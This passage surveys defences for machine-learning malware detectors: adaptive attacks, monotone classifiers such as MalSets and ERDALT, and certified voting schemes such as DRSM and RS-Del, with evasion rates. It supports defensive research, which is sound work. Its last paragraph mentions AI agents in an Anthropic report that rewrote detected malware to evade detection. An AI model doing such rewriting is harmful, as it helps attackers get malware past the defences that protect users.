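A defender has to commit to a design before the attacker responds to it. A fair test therefore lets the attacker study the finished defence, including any second model, rounding step or limit on what the detector reads, and design the attack around it. Reusing files that fooled the old model shows only whether those files still evade detection. PAD-SMA, for example, stopped nearly all σ-binary attacks when the attacker ignored its second model, but few when the attacker accounted for it.

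By this standard, the studies differ considerably:

| Study | Did the attack adapt to the defence? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, with full knowledge of each trained network | Only three attacks, the same ones used for training |
| Lucas and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, in the same way | The same three attacks |
| Chaudhary and Doppalpudi | Yes, according to the paper | All attacks follow gradients and edit only feature vectors |
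| Ponte and colleagues, compound detector | Partly; the best-informed attacker knew the signatures and decision trees | No attack on the emulator layer, and no knowledge of the thresholds |
| *EXE-Bench* | Partly, through queries | The 24 certificate-based variants faced only transferred attacks |
| *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* | No; all attacks came from a substitute model | No defence other than retraining |
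| Li and colleagues | Yes, with both attacks run again on every defended model | Only 20 steps for the pixel attack |

Twenty steps is four times the number used in training, but still a modest attack. The same kind of attack appeared ineffective against PAD-SMA until researchers ran it for many more steps and improved how it rounded its changes.

The simplest way for an attacker to adapt is to make larger changes than the defender trained for. This defeated the adversarially trained version of Magika. It also worked against AdvDA, where the version trained on small pixel changes let through 3.2% of attacks of that size and 75.9% of attacks four times as large. The raw-byte networks resisted larger changes better. In Lucas and colleagues' tests, a network trained on attacks that moved code and enlarged files by 1% resisted 5% enlargements almost as well as a network trained on those larger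 changes.

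## Defences that come with a proof

A detector that withstands every attack in one study may fail against a new one. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that, months before a leading 2018 conference, researchers broke six of the nine image-recognition defences accepted for it. A proof covers every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet. Among malware detectors, monotone classifiers come with a proof against any number of additions. Detectors that take a vote over parts of a file come with a proof that also covers other changes, but only up to a certain size.

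### Why additions cannot lower a monotone score

Write $x \le x'$ if no feature is smaller in $x'$ than in $x$. A detector $f$ is monotone if $x \le x'$ implies $f(x) \le f(x')$. Suppose it flags a malicious file, so $f(x) \ge t$. An additive attack can only produce some $x'$ with $x \le x'$, and therefore

$$f(x') \ge f(x) \ge t$$

The detector still flags the file, no matter how many features the attacker adds or how much they know about the detector.

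The proof needs features whose values an attacker can only raise. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) examines 13 categories of features of Windows programs to find them. An attacker can easily import a function that the program never uses, but removing one that it needs may break the program. An attacker can also strip a digital signature from a file but can hardly get one from Microsoft, so Incer and colleagues recorded the absence of a trusted signature, which an attacker can only change from 0 to 1. They turned counts into thresholds, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files, and dropped features that an attacker can change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. All or part of eight categories remained, with about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

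Incer and colleagues trained ensembles of decision trees on VirusTotal scans from 2011 to 2014, and tested them on the 40,000 scans that followed each of five dates. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of malware with 0.9% false positives, while the monotone detector caught 61.9% with 1.0%. They call this loss of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the monotone detector also used only half of the features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the monotone constraint itself.

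Most of the loss disappears if a file counts as malicious whenever either detector flags it. The two detectors' false positives add up, so each needs a stricter threshold. One such combination caught 73% of malware with about 1% false positives. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and no permitted change can hide those files. An attacker could still hide the 17% that only the other detector caught.

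Microsoft has used monotone models in its Defender antivirus product since late 2018, citing this research. They catch less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both kinds together. The company reports that each month, one of the monotone models blocked malware on about 200,000 devices that nothing else had caught. It also reports that attackers have posed as legitimate businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates. This weakens the assumption that attackers cannot get a trusted signature, although Incer and colleagues accepted only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures.

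### Every robust detector has a monotone form

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) proved that every robust detector amounts to a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features. They call a detector robust if no sequence of permitted changes can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one.

The verdict itself can serve as the processed feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. Robustness means that a permitted change never moves it from 1 to 0, and a classifier that returns this feature is monotone. The theorem therefore guarantees that a monotone form exists, but it doesn't show how to find one, because the feature in this construction is the finished detector. The theorem also applies only to verdicts, so a robust detector's score may still fall from 5 to 3 after an addition if the threshold is below 3.

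The proof requires that adding content to a file never lowers a feature, and standard features often lack this property. For example, EMBER records the share of each byte value in a file. If a byte value makes up 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes, adding 1,000 bytes with other values lowers its share from 10% to 5%. An attack that only adds content can therefore lower a feature, and a monotone classifier may then lower its score.

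Gimenez and colleagues designed ERDALT, a network meant to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. For each example, they subtract the original file's features from the altered file's. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with one to the equivalent CreateFileEx. The CreateFile count falls by one and the CreateFileEx count rises by one, so neither count is safe to use, but their sum does not change. ERDALT's first layer forms such weighted sums, and training penalises the layer whenever a known change would lower one of the sums. A monotone network then processes the sums.

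The guarantee follows from the first layer being linear. If $L$ is that layer and $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ are the changes that an attacker makes one after another, then

$$L(x + \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_n) = L(x) + L(\delta_1) + \dots + L(\delta_n) \ge L(x)$$

provided that $L(\delta_i) \ge 0$ for every change. This requires a finite list of all the changes an attacker can make, each with the same effect on every program. Code transplantation already breaks the second condition, since its side effects depend on what the app contains. Gimenez and colleagues accordingly describe ERDALT as only empirically robust.

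They trained it on 1,033 attack examples, then tested it by running eight black-box attacks on 200 detected malicious files. The first column of figures is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Detector using EMBER features | Ranks malware higher | Files that withstood all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
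| Ordinary network with ERDALT's first layer | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest, only features that no known attack lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

The monotone network did worse than the ordinary one on both measures, which shows that the constraint helps little with the wrong features. ERDALT improved on both, but a simpler method beat it. This method trains an ordinary random forest on only the features that none of the example attacks had lowered. The forest has no guarantee against other attacks. Monotone trees with the same features do have one, as long as new attacks never lower those features, but their ranking score was only 86.7%.

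### How MalSets combines evidence

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to prevent both cancellation and accumulation, the two ways in which added strings defeat DREBIN-style networks. MalSets processes an app in three steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI turns each string in the app into 3,072 numbers, whether or not the string occurred in the training data. A small network reduces these to 200 channel values.
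2. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the largest value that any string produces.
3. A final layer with non-negative weights adds up the 200 maxima to give the malware score.

If $\phi_j(s)$ is the value of string $s$ on channel $j$, the score of an app with the set of strings $S$ is

$$f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Adding strings to $S$ cannot lower a maximum, so the score never falls. Suppose there are two channels with weights 2 and 1, and an app has two strings with values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). The maxima are 0.9 and 0.4, and the score is 2.2. Adding a thousand strings with values (0.3, 0.2) leaves the score at 2.2, while adding one with values (0.1, 0.7) raises it to 2.5.

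Only the last step has to be constrained, so the small network can learn any relationship between a string and its channel values. This makes it less restricted than a network whose weights must all be non-negative. But constraining only the last layer is not enough in a network that sums its inputs. When Herzog and colleagues did this to DeepDrebin, its F1 fell from 37.5 to 17.5 and a white-box attacker still evaded it every time. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attack on header fields succeeded 58.5% of the time against a version of MalConv with the same partial constraint, compared with 26.5% against ordinary MalConv.

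### Twelve baselines and five attackers

Herzog and colleagues compared MalSets with twelve existing detectors on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024. About a tenth of the apps were malware, defined as at least two VirusTotal detections. The researchers trained each detector on the 2021 apps, then updated it every month with correct labels for 400 new apps, usually those with the least certain predictions. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

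All five attackers add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app, and differ in what they know:

- **Blind random** adds pieces without any knowledge of the detector's features.
- **Informed random** knows which features the detector uses and skips pieces that would not change them.
- **EvadeDroid** adds random pieces and keeps those that lower the score.
- **AdvDroidZero** uses the score to guide a search through code and manifest additions.
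- **White-box** knows the model and always adds the piece that lowers the score most, as in the code transplantation attack.

The table gives each detector's F1 score, in percent, without an attack, and each attacker's average monthly success rate. The first twelve rows are the existing detectors. MonoGBT is a version of Incer and colleagues' monotone trees, and a plus sign marks a version of DREBIN or DeepDrebin with no negative weights.

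| Detector | F1 | Blind random | Informed random | EvadeDroid | AdvDroidZero | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5 | 66.8% | 97.0% | 100% | 78.4% | 100% |
| SEC-SVM (linear) | 26.9 | 68.5% | 99.6% | 100% | 72.9% | 100% |
| Random forest (trees) | 38.3 | 78.7% | 92.6% | 91.8% | 79.8% | 100% |
| LSE-Forest (trees) | 24.2 | 87.8% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 87.9% | 100% |
| LightGBM (trees) | 38.1 | 67.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |
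| MonoGBT (trees) | 23.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MalCertain (network) | 29.9 | 82.6% | 96.3% | 81.7% | 85.7% | 95.7% |
| RAMDA (network) | 36.3 | 12.2% | 15.3% | 36.5% | 15.3% | 64.4% |
| HCC (network) | 38.1 | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| TIF (network) | 39.6 | 57.4% | 90.2% | 99.5% | 46.5% | 100% |
| DRMD (network) | 43.6 | 49.2% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 46.3% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin (network) | 37.5 | 49.5% | 76.8% | 99.4% | 30.2% | 100% |
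| DREBIN+ | 23.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin+ | 13.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MalSets without the monotone layer | 48.1 | 46.9% | 54.1% | 71.0% | 31.7% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who knows nothing about the features can get about half of the detected malware past DeepDrebin by adding harmless code at random, and more past most of the other baselines. White-box attacks succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against every non-monotone baseline except RAMDA, where they succeeded 64.4% of the time.

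The zeros follow from the proof, so the experiment mainly measures how much the guarantee reduces F1. MalSets has a higher F1 than ten of the twelve baselines, though its lead over three of them is no more than 0.3 points. Without the monotone layer, the same design reaches an F1 of 48.1, so the guarantee reduces F1 by about a fifth. The corresponding loss is 23% for DREBIN, 37% for LightGBM and 65% for DeepDrebin.

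A monotone detector has this drawback because it cannot count anything in an app's favour. If a harmless app contains every string that the detector uses from a malicious one, the harmless app must score at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, 14% with a list of 100,000, and 3% with all strings. This is the main argument for the text encoder.

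The text encoder's effect on F1 is less clear. Replacing the 10,000-string list with all strings raised MalSets' F1 from 35.0 to 38.4, but a monotone version with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no text encoder reached 40.5. The detector's confidence was a better guide to its errors with the encoder than in that version. A version that sums non-negative channel values instead of keeping the maximum is also monotone, so the guarantee still holds, and its F1 was 36.3.

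Retraining on attacked apps narrows the gap. In one test, the white-box attacker altered all malware from January 2022 onward, and the altered apps were among those analysts could label each month. Retraining the version without the monotone layer reduced attack success from 96.5% to 24.5%, and its F1 under attack was 36.7, close to MalSets' unchanged 38.4. Its F1 fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident the app was harmless, which made analysts less likely to label it. A defender who expects few attacks and can label new apps every month might reasonably choose the version without a guarantee.

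The proof covers only additions, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who can hide or replace a malicious app's own strings. Herzog and colleagues regard removing such strings without breaking the malware as an open problem. The attacks in the experiment used a stored record of how each piece of code changes the features, so nobody rebuilt and ran the attacked apps. All the apps came from one market. MalSets also has no protection against poisoning. Someone could add strings typical of malware to harmless apps that later enter the training data, which might cause the detector to give those strings less weight.

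### Voting over parts of a file

Monotonicity is of little use for networks that read raw bytes, because an attacker can overwrite bytes as well as add them, and a higher byte value is no more suspicious than a lower one. Certificates for these networks rely on votes. If each vote depends on a small part of the file, a limited change can affect only a limited number of votes.

Saha and colleagues' detector, DRSM, divides its two-megabyte input into equal windows. MalConv classifies each window separately, and the majority decides, with ties counting as malware. If the attacker alters one continuous stretch of $p$ bytes and each window has $w$ bytes, the change touches at most $\Delta = \lceil p/w \rceil + 1$ windows. The extra one is there because the stretch may start in the middle of a window. Each vote that switches sides narrows the majority by two, so a "malware" verdict is safe if

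$$n_{\text{malware}} \ge n_{\text{harmless}} + 2\Delta$$

Suppose 16 of 24 windows vote "malware" and eight vote "harmless". Each window holds about 85 KB, so a stretch of up to three windows' length, about 256 KB, can touch at most four windows. If all four switch, the vote is tied at 12 to 12 and the detector still flags the file. A fifth switched vote would make it 11 to 13, so the certificate covers no more than four. This type of certificate is called derandomised smoothing because the file is divided into windows in a fixed way, not at random.

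Using more windows gives stronger certificates but lowers accuracy, because smaller windows may contain too little evidence for a reliable vote. Certified accuracy is the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change of the stated kind.

| Windows | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, change no longer than one window | Certified, change of about 250 KB |
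|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| 24 | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% |

MalConv without windows was 98.6% accurate. The certified figures include harmless files whose "harmless" verdict is secure. Securing that verdict does nothing to stop evasion, so the figures don't measure the share of malware that an attacker cannot hide.

The count of affected windows also assumes that everything outside the altered stretch stays in place. If an attacker inserts ten bytes near the beginning, all later content shifts by ten bytes and every later window changes slightly. The guarantee therefore suits overwriting and appending much better than insertion.

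In tests on 200 malicious files, DRSM also resisted some attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. Moving code around the file succeeded 89.5% of the time against MalConv, 35.5% against DRSM with eight windows and 1% with 24. Enlarging a header at the start of the file, which shifts the content behind it, succeeded 98% of the time against MalConv, 78% against DRSM with eight windows and 1% with 24. These low rates were measured in experiments rather than proven, so a better attack could raise them.

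### Voting over randomly deleted bytes

RS-Del, from Huang and colleagues, covers insertions, deletions and replacements anywhere in the file. It deletes each byte with a fixed probability $q$, such as 99.5%, and has a version of MalConv classify what is left. It repeats this on the order of a thousand times with different random deletions and takes a vote. The network trains on files shortened in the same way.

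The certificate limits the number of bytes that an attacker edits, $r$. Suppose the attacker replaces $r$ bytes. With probability $q^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the network sees exactly what it would have seen from the original file. The edits can therefore affect at most a share $1 - q^r$ of the votes. If a share $\mu$ of the votes was "malicious" before the attack, at least $\mu - (1 - q^r)$ still is afterwards. The verdict is safe as long as this is at least one half, which gives

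$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log q}$$

With $q = 0.995$ and 90% of the votes for "malicious", the largest certified $r$ is 101 bytes. The same bound holds for insertions and deletions. Since the detector estimates $\mu$ from a sample of votes, the certificate holds only with a chosen high probability.

Even a unanimous vote certifies no more than 138 bytes at this deletion rate. The median in Huang and colleagues' tests was 137, so the votes for a typical file were almost unanimous and a more accurate network could hardly improve the result. To certify larger changes, the defender has to delete more bytes:

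| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

These figures come from a dataset of public Windows files. On a second dataset, from VirusTotal, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy by more, from 98.9% to 86.9%.

A defender can also make malicious files harder to disguise by making harmless files easier to disguise as malware, which few people have a reason to do. If the defender flags files with less than half of the votes for "malicious", an attacker has to overturn more of those votes. Huang and colleagues raised the median certified change for malware this way to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. By the formula, that corresponds to flagging a file when only about 5% of the votes are "malicious".

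Ponte and colleagues kept a plain majority vote for the certifiable detectors in their benchmark, because changing the threshold to meet a false-positive target might invalidate the certificates. RS-Del shows that a certificate can hold at a different threshold if the proof accounts for it.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to EMBER features. It divides the 2,381 features into groups of about 50, sets a random 20% of the groups to zero, adds noise to some of the remaining features, and takes the majority of 50 votes produced this way. The paper describes the result as a formal guarantee within a certain radius. The reasoning behind DRSM would not give a guarantee at these settings, because an attacker who changes a single group affects every vote that includes it, which is about 80% of the votes and enough to overturn any majority.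 RS-Del gets its guarantee by deleting nearly all of the input, so a small change is absent from most votes.

### What the proofs assume and what attackers do

According to Microsoft, attackers commonly stuff malware with harmless content. Monotone detectors are built to stop this tactic, but byte certificates are usually too small to cover it. In the tests on commercial products described earlier, the GAMMA attack more than tripled the size of files, while RS-Del's median certificate covered edits amounting to 0.06% of a file.

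RS-Del's certificates are better suited to small edits that remove a recognisable pattern. Huang and colleagues ran a public set of YARA rules, which analysts write to recognise malware, on a sample of files. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of these rules with a change of that size. RS-Del's certified accuracy for changes of up to 128 bytes was 91%. Most published attacks on raw-byte detectors change more than this. When Huang and colleagues ran six of them without a limit on size, four made changes much larger than RS-Del can certify. RS-Del still lowered the success rate of a code-moving attack by 20 percentage points, but the proof does not guarantee that reduction.

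Byte certificates also cover every edit within the limit, including the many that would stop the program from working. The smallest change that helps a real attacker may therefore be considerably larger than the certified limit.

The protection from a monotone detector depends largely on whether the attacker has the malware's source code. Gimenez and colleagues point out that tools can add sections to a finished program automatically, while removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from its developers may not have. The developers do have it, as did the AI agents in Anthropic's report that rewrote detected malware. Such rewriting removes the evidence a monotone detector relies on and changes far more bytes than any of these certificates cover.
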